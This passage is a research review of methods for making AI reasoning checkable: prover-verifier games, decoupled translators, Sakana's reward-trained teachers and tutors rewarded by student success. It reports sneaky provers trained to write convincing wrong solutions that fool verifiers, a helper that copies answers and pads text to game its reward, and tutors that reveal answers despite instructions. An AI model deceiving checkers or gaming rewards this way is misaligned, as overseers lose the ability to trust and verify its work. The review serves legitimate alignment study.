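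- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

The correctness-gated convincingness reward is

- V if the solution suits the role
- −2 otherwise, which is lower than practically any verifier score

The remaining reward is V alone, with no roles and no use of the program's mark.

Suppose the prover, in the helpful role, writes four solutions with scores of 1.5, 1.1, −0.4 and −1.0. The average is 0.3.

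| Solution | V | V′ | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −2 | 1.1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1 | −2 | −1.0 |

The gated reward ranks both correct solutions above both wrong ones, as the theorem requires. The signed reward does not, because it gives −0.8 to the convincing wrong solution and −1 to the unconvincing correct one. The signed reward puts convincingness ahead of correctness for any solution with a below-average score.

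Yet training worked better with the signed reward. With it, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round to match the helpful prover's scores, a sign that the verifier was improving. With the gated reward, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward lets the two roles develop different styles. In the sneaky role, it immediately favours any wrong answer. A wrong, unconvincing solution with a score of −1.0 receives −1.0, while a correct one receives −2, so the prover can first learn to be wrong in a crude, recognisable way and only later learn to convince the verifier. The signed reward gives −1 to every unconvincing solution, right or wrong, so a wrong answer has no advantage unless it is also convincing. The training curves are consistent with this explanation, since under the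 gated reward the sneaky prover's accuracy collapsed quickly while its verifier scores rose slowly.

Once the styles differ, the next verifier can separate right solutions from wrong ones by style, without checking any mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Its score is the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of one helpful and one sneaky solution, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the signed reward, the score approached 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under the gated reward, it stayed high in every round.

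The comparison was not quite fair to the gated reward. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the signed reward, then reused that mixture for the gated reward. They also skipped human tests for the gated reward because training with it had gone badly, so its solutions may have been more readable than the training curves suggest.

### When the verifier's score is the whole reward

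Using V alone as the reward resembles ordinary training from human feedback, in which a model maximises the score of another model that predicts what people prefer. Kirchner and colleagues call this version iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops working once people aim for it. The prover had no assigned role, and in each round it maximised the verifier's score until its average accuracy over the latest 80 steps fell below 20 percent. The trainer then added a balanced sample of right and wrong solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's data.

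The 20 percent figure is a stopping rule, so it doesn't show where accuracy would have settled. The number of steps the prover took to reach it is more informative. That number generally grew over the rounds, although it sometimes fell for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer defeat them within 8,000 steps.

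A verifier retrained on its own mistakes can thus become hard to exploit even if the prover's reward doesn't depend on correctness. But the verifier was still trained on the program's marks, and every round before it became hard to exploit ended with a prover that wrote mostly wrong solutions. Training against this kind of prover also only sometimes protected the verifier from attackers trained with the other two rewards. When people judged solutions from three rounds of this training, their accuracy did not change significantly.

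### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the solutions were legible to people. They asked 75 paid judges to decide, within 45 seconds, whether a whole solution was valid. The judges had no calculator or scratch paper, received no feedback, and worked for at most four hours each. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a model trained with a reward for correct answers only. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in random order, and they collected 15,983 judgements in total.

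Training only for correctness made solutions much harder to judge. They grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, the judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking would be most useful.

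Over the rounds, human judges evaluated the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. The prover had not been trained on human judgements, so a skill it learned against small verifiers carried over to people. By the end, judges were as accurate on its solutions as on those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations. The game therefore preserved the starting model's legibility but did not improve on it.

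The 45-second time limit affects these results. A judge with so little time will do badly on a long solution even if every line is clear, and the instructions warned that there might not be time to read everything. Some of the damage from correctness-only training may therefore come from the length of the solutions. Judges with ten minutes might have found the multiple methods redundant, or even useful as a cross-check, but the unintelligible late solutions would probably still have confused them.

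Other human results come from an earlier pilot with 10 judges and a one-minute limit. In that pilot, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, which suggests that errors too subtle for the verifier are also too subtle for people. The flat result for the score-only reward also comes from this pilot. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because judges saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have learned or tired. Learning should have raised accuracy on later rounds, so it cannot explain the decline on sneaky solutions, but fatigue could. Either effect could have hidden a real change under the score-only reward. The finding about helpful solutions is much more secure because it comes from the larger study, which used random order.

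### How small the verifier can be

Training worked similarly for verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It failed below and above that range, in different ways.

With a verifier at a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and the prover became both inaccurate and hard to read. When asked about Shawna's father, it wrote several lines introducing "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", then converted the ages into sums of money and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier this small may be unable to check even simple arithmetic, in which case the prover can only learn to write whatever the verifier happens to score highly.

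Training the prover with a verifier of the same size produced accurate solutions that people found hard to judge, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes when the two models are alike. The solutions may have been hard to judge because a large verifier can follow a badly written solution or work out the answer itself, which would give the prover little incentive to write clearly. No experiment tested this explanation.

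These limits are tentative. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the data mixture for only one verifier size, a thousandth of the prover's, and say that poor settings might explain the failures at the extremes. The human evidence on the equal-sized verifier also comes from the flawed pilot. The range of workable verifier sizes may depend on the task, because a verifier that can follow grade-school arithmetic might be far too weak for a research proof.

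### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that it improved half as much as that model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60 and 80 percent, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap a legibility tax. The phrase builds on *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), which defines a performance tax as the performance lost to alignment compared with an unaligned baseline.

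The size of the tax depends on the baseline. An earlier checkpoint of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate but easier to judge, and might have matched the helpful prover in both respects. Kirchner and colleagues mention this possibility and know of no principled way to choose when to stop training. They also note that their prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. People seldom do both at once, and a model that could first reason freely might lose less accuracy.

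Later studies agree that training for correctness often harms readability, but they differ on whether preventing this requires a significant tradeoff. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* used a different measure, whether a weak model can finish a task from partial reasoning, and found that the best-performing of 12 reasoning models ranked lowest. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers. They deleted the final answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than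 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues then added the sufficiency test to the reward for correctness. Sufficiency rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with correctness-only training. A model could cheat on this test by copying the question into its reasoning, but sufficiency also rose on a stricter version that deleted paraphrases of the question.

This is evidence that rewarding readable reasoning need not lower accuracy, but the requirement was much weaker than OpenAI's. GPT-4o-mini was chosen as a strong reader, so it could fill gaps that would stop a small verifier or a hurried person. Two answers can also match even if the steps are wrong. The experiment had no sneaky prover and no human judges. The model could also learn many of the tasks without using its written reasoning, so extra demands on that reasoning would reduce accuracy only slightly on those tasks.

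### Separating the answer from the proof

Kim and Lee followed up the suggestion that solving a problem and presenting the solution should be separate jobs. In their decoupled game, a fixed solver, trained only for correctness, produces a solution. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

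This changes the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be correct on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the proof whenever the answer is correct. A model can then count as checkable even if it sometimes gets problems wrong, as real models do. Kim and Lee prove a matching theorem: the equilibria of their game are the states in which the translator is faithful and the checking is complete and sound. Like Kirchner and colleagues' proof, theirs assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

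The translator's reward is a version of the signed reward. Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores within each group of four texts, as GRPO does with rewards. A text that breaks its role or scores below average earns −2. Otherwise, a sneaky text earns its rescaled score, and a faithful text earns its rescaled score if the solver's answer was correct and the negative of that score if the answer was wrong.

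The last rule seems meant to stop the translator from making the solver's mistakes convincing, but it only partly does so. Suppose the solver is wrong and the four faithful texts have rescaled scores of 1.44, 0.36, −0.60 and −1.20. Their rewards are −1.44, −0.36, −2 and −2. The most convincing text earns less than the mildly convincing one but more than the two unconvincing ones. With four texts, above-average texts always earn more than below-average ones, because no rescaled score can exceed 1.73 and the penalty for a below-average score is 2. So when the solver is wrong, the reward still favours texts that are somewhat more convincing than average.

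The solver and translator were based on Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier on a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows.

| System | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, and the legibility tax nearly disappeared. This follows almost directly from the design, because the faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that wrote nonsense above the answer would score just as well. Whether translation is useful depends on how readable the proofs are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

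Kim and Lee had no human judges, and their evidence on readability is training curves and sample outputs. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had probably become harder to fool. The faithful translator's proofs became shorter and more structured. In the published sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the faithful translator worked through 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it stopped at 126 and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's text after eight rounds has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The two proofs differ mainly in their last line, so a verifier could tell them apart only by doing the missing addition itself. This is only one easy problem, but in it training removed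 the step that a reader would need to check.

The 22.3 percent figure for the ordinary game also needs care. In Kim and Lee's rerun, the ordinary prover achieved about a quarter of the solver's improvement over the base model, compared with half in OpenAI's experiments. The rerun used much smaller models, a different optimiser and a different loss for the verifier, and it gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. It also ended at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Kim and Lee suggest the gap may also exist because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof, while the translator started from the solver's full working. Testing an ordinary prover with a private scratchpad would show how much of the tax comes from this, but they left that for future work.

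Another advantage of a separate translator is that it puts no pressure on the solver's own reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues, who had proposed a separate translator as future work, warned that any such pressure might lower a model's performance and encourage it to hide its intentions. However, the proof may not reflect how the solver reached its answer, so a person who checks it can learn whether the answer is right but not why the solver gave it.

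## Explanations rewarded by a student's likelihood of the solution (Reinforcement-Learned Teachers)

Kim and Lee's translator starts from a finished answer and writes the proof that leads to it. Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI had already built a model that works similarly in 2025, which they call a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher. The teacher receives a problem and its correct solution and writes the reasoning that connects them. A second model, the student, reads the problem and the reasoning, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability that the student then assigns to the solution.

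The helper and the reader each have 7 billion weights and descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the reader is not a weaker model. The helper has an advantage because it is given the solution. The reader stays frozen and is used only to compute the reward. After the helper is trained, its explanations become training data for separate models, the students, which must then solve new problems on their own.

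### Working backwards from the solution

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing about problems it never solves. A helper with the solution in its prompt only has to explain it, and the likelihood reward can rank its explanations from the first training step. A small model can therefore learn to explain problems it could not have solved.

The solutions are usually short write-ups rather than bare answers. One programming problem in the data is to find how many sheets of paper a printer needs to print N pages double-sided. The solution describes the approach, gives code that computes (N + 1) // 2, where // means division rounded down, and comments on each step. The explanation is the exploratory reasoning that might have come before the solution, such as trying N = 5 and N = 4 and noticing that when N is odd, the last page needs its own sheet.

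The helper's prompt contains the problem and then the solution, and the helper writes the explanation last. For the reader, the trainer moves the explanation in front of the solution, where a reasoning model would normally think. Students later train on this rearranged text, unedited.

Before reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues briefly trained the helper on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, to accustom it to the format. The reader was a Qwen model that the company Bespoke Labs had already trained on R1's reasoning. They then trained the helper with GRPO for 125 steps, using 64 explanations per problem and 1,024 per step, so the run covered about 2,000 of the nearly 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Training needed only one machine with eight graphics processors, and writing the explanations took more than 90 percent of the time.

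### The two parts of the reward

Let x be the problem, a the solution, z the explanation, T the helper and W the reader. The reward is

solution term = average of log W(token of a | x, z) + α × the minimum of the same quantity

KL term = average of KL(T ‖ W) at each token of z + α × the maximum of the same quantity

reward = solution term − λ × KL term

with λ = 3 and α = 0.01. Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it.

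The solution term is a likelihood reward computed per token, so that rewards for long and short solutions have similar scales. The minimum identifies the solution token to which the student assigned the lowest probability, perhaps a number that the explanation never established, whereas an average over several hundred tokens would hide that low value.

The KL term measures how plausible each step of the explanation is to a model that has not seen the solution. At every token, the trainer compares the helper's next-token distribution, given the problem, the solution and the explanation so far, with the reader's, given only the problem and the explanation so far. If the helper opens with the final answer, the divergence is large because that token has a probability near 1 under the helper's distribution and a low probability under the reader's. The divergence is small when a step follows from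 the previous ones. The maximum divergence over all tokens measures the biggest leap in the explanation.

Cetin and colleagues chose the weights so that the parts of the reward would have similar sizes on the starting helper's texts. Small changes to the weights barely affected how the reward ranked explanations, so they did not search extensively for better values. They also subtracted 1 from the reward of any explanation that lacked the required markers or ran past 16,384 tokens.

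An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms interact. The problem is to find the price of 12 pens if three cost 2 dollars. The solution is "They cost 8 dollars", counted as four tokens. There are two explanations, one that works through the steps, also shortened to four tokens, and one that just repeats the solution.

When the copying helper reaches "8", it gives that token a probability of 0.95, while the reader gives it 0.10. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is

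0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) = 1.99

| Explanation (all numbers invented) | Reader's probabilities for the solution tokens | Solution term | Divergence at each explanation token | KL term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked steps | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.92 | −0.24 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Copied solution | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.05, 0.10, 1.99, 0.06 | 0.57 | −1.72 |

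The copy scores higher on the solution term alone, but the KL term reverses the order because of a single token. In a real solution of several hundred tokens, most of the copied prose would be fairly predictable, which would lower the average divergence and narrow the margin.

### Which explanations score best

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) relates this reward to a standard inequality in statistics, the evidence lower bound. For any helper T,

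log W(a | x) ≥ average of log W(a | x, z) − KL(T(z | x, a) ‖ W(z | x))

where the average runs over the helper's explanations. The left side is the log-probability that the reader reaches the solution from the problem alone, taking all the reasoning it might produce into account. The right side has the same form as the reward of Cetin and colleagues. The two sides are equal when the helper writes each explanation with probability proportional to

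W(z | x) × W(a | x, z)

The first factor is the chance that the reader would have produced this reasoning unaided, and the second is the chance that the reasoning leads the reader to the solution. The ideal helper therefore reproduces the reader's own successful reasoning, even if the reader would find that reasoning only once in ten thousand attempts. If the helper copies the solution instead, the second factor is high but the first is tiny, because the reader would almost never start a hard problem by writing out the correct solution. *RAVR* (2025) derives the same objective for a single model that reasons both with and without the answer.

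*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* describes the Sakana reward as "intuitively designed", and it does depart from the inequality. With a weight λ on the divergence, the second factor is raised to the power 1/λ, so λ = 3 favours plausibility over helpfulness. Averaging over tokens also weakens the penalty on leaps in longer explanations. For a solution of 300 tokens and an explanation of 3,000, each unit of total divergence lowers the reward as much as losing 0.3 units of the solution's total log-likelihood. If the explanation grows to 6,000 tokens, this falls to 0.15 units.

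The reward also depends on one particular wording of the solution. A student might be likely to give the right solution in different words but still assign a low probability to the reference text, so the teacher can increase its reward by steering the student toward the reference's phrasing. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* shows that when many wordings are correct, the likelihood of a single one can be a noisier estimate of success than letting the model answer and checking the result. Its own method can optionally use answer checking instead.

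### Copying and padding

Cetin and colleagues trained one new helper without the KL term and another without the minimum and maximum.

The helper without the KL term learned to repeat the solution. For the printing problem, its "explanation" was the solution's text, including the description of the approach and the code. Its explanations also became much shorter.

Students trained on this output averaged 34.1 percent on three tests of mathematics and science, compared with 39.2 for the same model without extra training and 49.5 for students of the full helper. Most of the drop was on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 74.2 percent before training to 63.8. This is probably because the students learned to write a polished solution where they should have been reasoning, and had no solution to copy on a new problem.

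This is the clearest recorded case of a helper exploiting a likelihood reward, because the experiment shows both the copied text and the harm to students. A held-out reader would not have exposed the problem, because language models tend to assign high probability to text they have just read. The harm appeared only when students solved new problems without the helper's text.

Without the minimum and maximum terms, the helper's explanations were almost twice as long as R1's, while the full helper's were 39 percent longer. On the printing problem, the helper without these terms found the right formula early and then repeatedly checked it for the same small values of N. Cetin and colleagues attribute this to the average. Suppose an explanation of 100 tokens contains one leap with a divergence of 2 and 99 tokens at 0.1. Adding 100 tokens of easy repetition at 0.05 lowers the average from 0.119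 to about 0.085 without making the leap any easier to follow.

The maximum is 2 before and after the padding, so it does not directly cancel this gain. It may discourage padding indirectly, because each extra token could raise it and because shrinking the worst leap leaves less for padding to dilute. The experiment removed the minimum and maximum together, so its results don't establish which one mattered. Students trained on the padded explanations averaged 47.4, only 2.1 points below students of the full helper.

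### Students taught by a small helper

The main comparison is with a Bespoke Labs dataset that contains R1's reasoning for the same problems, cleaned up by another model. Both datasets have the same solutions, and only the reasoning differs. Cetin and colleagues trained students of two sizes, either on all the problems or on a random 1,000. The scores are averages over the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

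| Reasoning used to train the student | 7B student (percent) | 32B student (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| R1, 1,000 problems | 42.4 | 65.6 |
| Helper, 1,000 problems | 47.4 | 71.4 |
| R1, 17,000 problems | 46.6 | 71.5 |
| Helper, 17,000 problems | 49.5 | 73.2 |

The larger student has more than four times as many weights as the helper. It did about as well with 1,000 of the helper's explanations as with 17,000 of R1's. Students of this size trained on two other datasets, built from different large models' reasoning, scored 60.8 and 66.4 percent. The student that scored 66.4 percent reached 69.8 percent when the researchers forced it to think longer.

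For the full datasets, Sakana AI's announcement gives different figures, which are relative improvements over the untrained model rather than scores. With the smaller student, they are 26.3 percent for the helper and 18.9 percent for R1.

With all 17,000 problems, the helper's lead is small. Each student answered each question once, and the AIME has 30 problems, so the 3.3-point difference there at both sizes is a single problem. But the helper's students scored higher on all three tests in each of the four comparisons with R1, which is unlikely to be chance. The lead is also larger with 1,000 problems, at 5 to 6 points. On OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese, the helper's students were ahead by about 3 points at the smaller size and 4 at the larger. On programming problems, R1's student was slightly ahead at the smaller size and the two were level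 at the larger.

The small helper model still depended on R1. It learned its format from R1's reasoning, and the reader that scored it had also trained on R1's reasoning. The results show that with this preparation and access to the solutions, a small model can write better training data than R1's own cleaned-up reasoning. Cetin and colleagues list the need for examples of reasoning and for known solutions among the limitations. In fields without known solutions, a larger model might have to supply them.

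Cetin and colleagues also trained another 7-billion-weight model in the usual way, with a reward for correct answers, and used its reasoning to prepare a fresh student for its own round of reinforcement learning. After its reinforcement learning, the student scored 38.6 percent, or 43.9 percent if a GPT model had first tidied the reasoning. Students scored 50.5 percent when prepared with the helper's explanations, 48.3 percent with R1's reasoning, and 40.8 percent with no preparation.

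This supports the idea that training a model to solve problems does not make it good at explaining them. But the two small models differed in more than their rewards. The one trained for correctness never saw the solutions and apparently had no early training on R1's reasoning. To test the effect of the reward alone, an experiment would have to give both models the same solutions and the same early training.

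### Does the reward predict learning?

The reward measures the probability a frozen model assigns to the solution after reading an explanation. The goal is for a student to improve after training on thousands of explanations, which some later systems measure directly. Cetin and colleagues tested whether their measure, which needs less compute, was a good substitute.

The researchers sampled 16 explanations for each problem from the helper as it was just before reinforcement learning. They ranked each set of 16 by reward and built 16 datasets, the first from the top-ranked explanation for each problem, the second from the second-ranked, and so on. They then trained a separate student on each dataset. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's performance was above 0.89.

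Students therefore learn more from explanations with higher rewards, at least when the helper has not yet been trained on the reward. The result is weaker evidence about texts that appear only after long optimisation, which is when copying became a problem for the helper without the KL term. Part of the correlation could also come from the lowest ranks, if many of those explanations were broken or cut off.

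The top-ranked dataset alone gave a student 90 percent of the improvement from R1's reasoning. R1's reasoning added 7.4 points, so sampling 16 explanations and keeping the best would bring the student to about 46 percent, compared with 49.5 percent after reinforcement learning. By this rough estimate, using the reward only to filter explanations would give nearly two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave.

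The helper also worked on a type of problem it had not been trained on. In the countdown task, a model must combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Cetin and colleagues gave the helper 16,000 of these problems with their solutions and trained a student on its explanations. The student solved more of the 1,000 test problems than a model trained directly on countdown with a reward for correct answers.

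The student trained by direct practice scored 50.8 percent, barely above the 49.2 percent of students that had seen only the original mathematics and coding problems. The problems it solved overlapped by more than 98.5 percent with those solved by a model trained only on R1's reasoning. The helper's explanations added some new abilities, but practice apparently added few.

However, the helper's student saw worked solutions to 16,000 countdown problems, while the model that practised directly saw none, so some of the student's advantage may come from the solutions. The comparison did not include a student trained on the same solutions with explanations from an untrained helper, which would have shown how much the helper's training contributed.

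### The danger of explaining toward a known answer

Showing a model the answer before it writes its reasoning can make that reasoning worse training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write two sets of reasoning for 935 mathematics problems. The model saw only the problem for the first set, and for the second it also saw the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and trained a copy of the same model on each set.

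The copy trained on reasoning written without the answer scored 95.1 percent on MATH-500, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on reasoning written toward the answer scored 78.9 percent. On recent AIME problems, the gap was 27 points. Reasoning written toward the answer often stated it within the first fifth of the text, and the copy trained on this reasoning did the same on problems where it had not been given the answer. It also wrote longer responses and sometimes never finished.

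Most of the drop in performance came from the instruction. When the model still saw the answer but had to derive it before stating it, the drop on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. With more neutral instructions, it was about 1 point.

The Sakana helper's prompt resembles the harmful condition, because it asks for considerations leading to a solution it already contains. But Lee and colleagues used no reward, so nothing discouraged early answers. Sakana's KL term penalises them, since a reader without the solution would not expect them. Removing that term lowered the MATH-500 score by 10 points, which looks like damage similar to that in the harmful condition. Qwen3-8B's score also had more room to fall, because it was already near the top of the scale, while the students of Cetin and colleagues started at 74.2 percent and reached 82.8 with the full helper.

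The KL term may remove only part of the harm. A direct test would compare the trained helper's explanations with reasoning that the same model wrote without seeing the solutions, keeping only the reasoning that reached correct answers.

Telling the helper not to reveal the answer would probably be a poor substitute for the KL term. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction reduces the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer but makes the writing process depend more on the answer, since the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The KL term compares probabilities instead of words, so it can penalise this dependence even when no part of the answer appears in the text. Peng and colleagues instead have the model first write an abstract outline to guide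 the full reasoning, which reduced both the overlap and the dependence.

### Successors that keep the plausibility test

Later systems have kept the idea that a reader without the solution should find each step plausible, but several no longer use the likelihood of the solution as a reward.

In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite R1's existing reasoning. One part of the reward is nearly the same KL term, comparing the rewriter's distribution with that of a student that has not seen the original text. The other part rewards agreement between the student's predictions of the answer after the rewritten reasoning and after the original, so the rewriter gains nothing by making the answer more probable than the original did. The reward is zero if the rewritten text still contains abandoned lines of reasoning or a mention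 of being a rewrite.

Students generally learned more from this rewritten reasoning than from R1's own. Luo and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to removing false starts, while the Sakana helper wrote longer explanations than R1 and added checks. Both changes improved the training data, so length alone doesn't seem to make reasoning better or worse for teaching. The helper's checks may be a different kind of extra text from R1's false starts.

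Chakraborty and colleagues took another route in a 2026 method that *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) describes. Their helper also sees a reference solution, but it has to write complete reasoning that a checker marks right or wrong. The trainer multiplies the mark by a score for how little the text surprises a frozen student:

score = exp[−(λ/β) × log(average of exp(β × d))]

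where d is the surprise at each token. This replaces the separate average and maximum with one adjustable quantity. When β is close to zero, the expression after λ is the average surprise, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. With the four divergences of the copied solution in the pen example, it would move from 0.55 to 1.99. Because the two parts multiply, wrong reasoning earns nothing however natural it seems, whereas the Sakana reward lets a gain in one part make up for a loss in the other.

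All these helpers write for a student that stays fixed during the helper's training. As a student improves, it finds once-difficult steps easy, so the ideal explanation changes. Cetin and colleagues suggested training helper and student together, or letting one model play both roles, but tried neither. Their helpers, readers and students all came from the Qwen2.5 family, so it is unclear how well explanations written for one family would suit another.

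*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. In the teacher role, the model sees extra information such as a worked solution. It earns a reward for completing the task and incurs a KL penalty for departing from what the student role would currently write. In the student role, it sees only the problem and writes its own attempt. Training then moves the student's probability for each token in that attempt toward the teacher's, so the student learns from its own text instead of from explanations that the teacher wrote.

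A teacher's corrections provably push a fixed student in exactly the direction of higher reward if the teacher's probability for each token is proportional to the student's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the token's benefit. This product has the same form as the ideal helper's distribution, which multiplies plausibility by usefulness. The proof does not cover the full method, in which updating the teacher also changes the student.

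On competition mathematics, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 72.1 percent with this method, compared with 68.4 percent for ordinary training on correct answers. When the same model acted as the teacher without being trained to teach, the student reached 61.2 percent. A related method that trains the student on text written by the teacher reached 42.3 percent.

The ranking was different on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks in simulated apps. The method of Ardywibowo and colleagues scored 51.9 percent, below both ordinary training (62.2) and the method that trains on the teacher's text (59.9). It scored highest, at 72.1 percent, only after they added a reward for the student's own success.

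## Tutors rewarded when a simulated student solves the problem (PedagogicalRL and Sherpa)

The Sakana helper wrote one explanation per problem, and students later trained on the text. In PedagogicalRL and Sherpa, the helper is a tutor that talks with a frozen student model over several turns. The student then tries the problem, and the tutor receives a solve-rate reward based on how often the student succeeds. The easiest way to raise this reward is to tell the student the answer. PedagogicalRL lowers the reward for the whole conversation if a judge model rejects the teaching, while Sherpa blocks unacceptable messages before they reach the student.

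### PedagogicalRL: student success minus a penalty

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tutor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The student has slightly more parameters than the tutor but solves about 25 percent of the problems, compared with the tutor's 66 percent. The training set has 10,000 mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer.

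About half of the conversations open with the student's attempt and half with a message from the tutor. They last at most 16 turns, and the tutor can end them sooner. The student then writes eight complete solutions with the conversation in its context, and a program computes the share that are correct.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also judges the conversation, using two prompts. With the first, it checks whether the tutor gave away the answer or revealed too many key steps at once. With the second, it judges style, and is instructed to reject a conversation if, for example, the tutor talks more than the student, writes very long messages or switches language. The model runs each prompt twice, and a conversation passes only if all four verdicts are favourable.

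reward = student's success rate − λ × (1 if any verdict is unfavourable, otherwise 0)

The weight λ sets how much reward a conversation loses when the judge rejects the teaching. Suppose λ is 0.75 and a tutor states the answer, after which the student succeeds every time. The judge rejects the conversation, so its reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. An accepted conversation gets a higher reward if it brings the student's success rate to 0.5, but a lower one if it brings the rate only to 0.125. Stating the answer therefore still earns more reward when guidance achieves very little. Once λ reaches 1, no rejected conversation can earn more than an accepted one.

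Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used a judge from another model family to detect leakage.

| Tutor | Gain in student's success (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
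| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Judge's verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, although it was prompted never to reveal the answer. This brought the student's accuracy to about 60 percent, close to the tutor's own, which is roughly the limit for a student who copies. Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and student success. However, the tutor trained with λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one trained with λ = 1, so small differences between neighbouring settings are probably noise. The tutor that learned only from the judge's verdicts rarely leaked, but it helped the student less than the untrained tutor did.

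Some leakage remained even with λ above 1, where the penalty for telling outweighs any gain in the student's success rate. One cause may be that GRPO scores each conversation relative to others about the same problem. If the judge rejects all eight conversations in a group, each loses the same λ and the penalty cancels. The update then favours the conversation with the highest success rate, which may be the one that told the student most. In a stricter variant, every rejected conversation gets the same fixed reward, so a group in which all eight are rejected has no effect on training. With λ = 1, this variant cut leakage from 18.4 to 5.3 percent, but the student's gain fell from 24.7 to 12.6 points.

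Training the tutor with the stricter reward did little harm to its own math ability. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.8 percent to 86.1 percent, whereas supervised training on conversations that had passed the judge lowered it to 79.5 percent.

### What counts as giving the answer away

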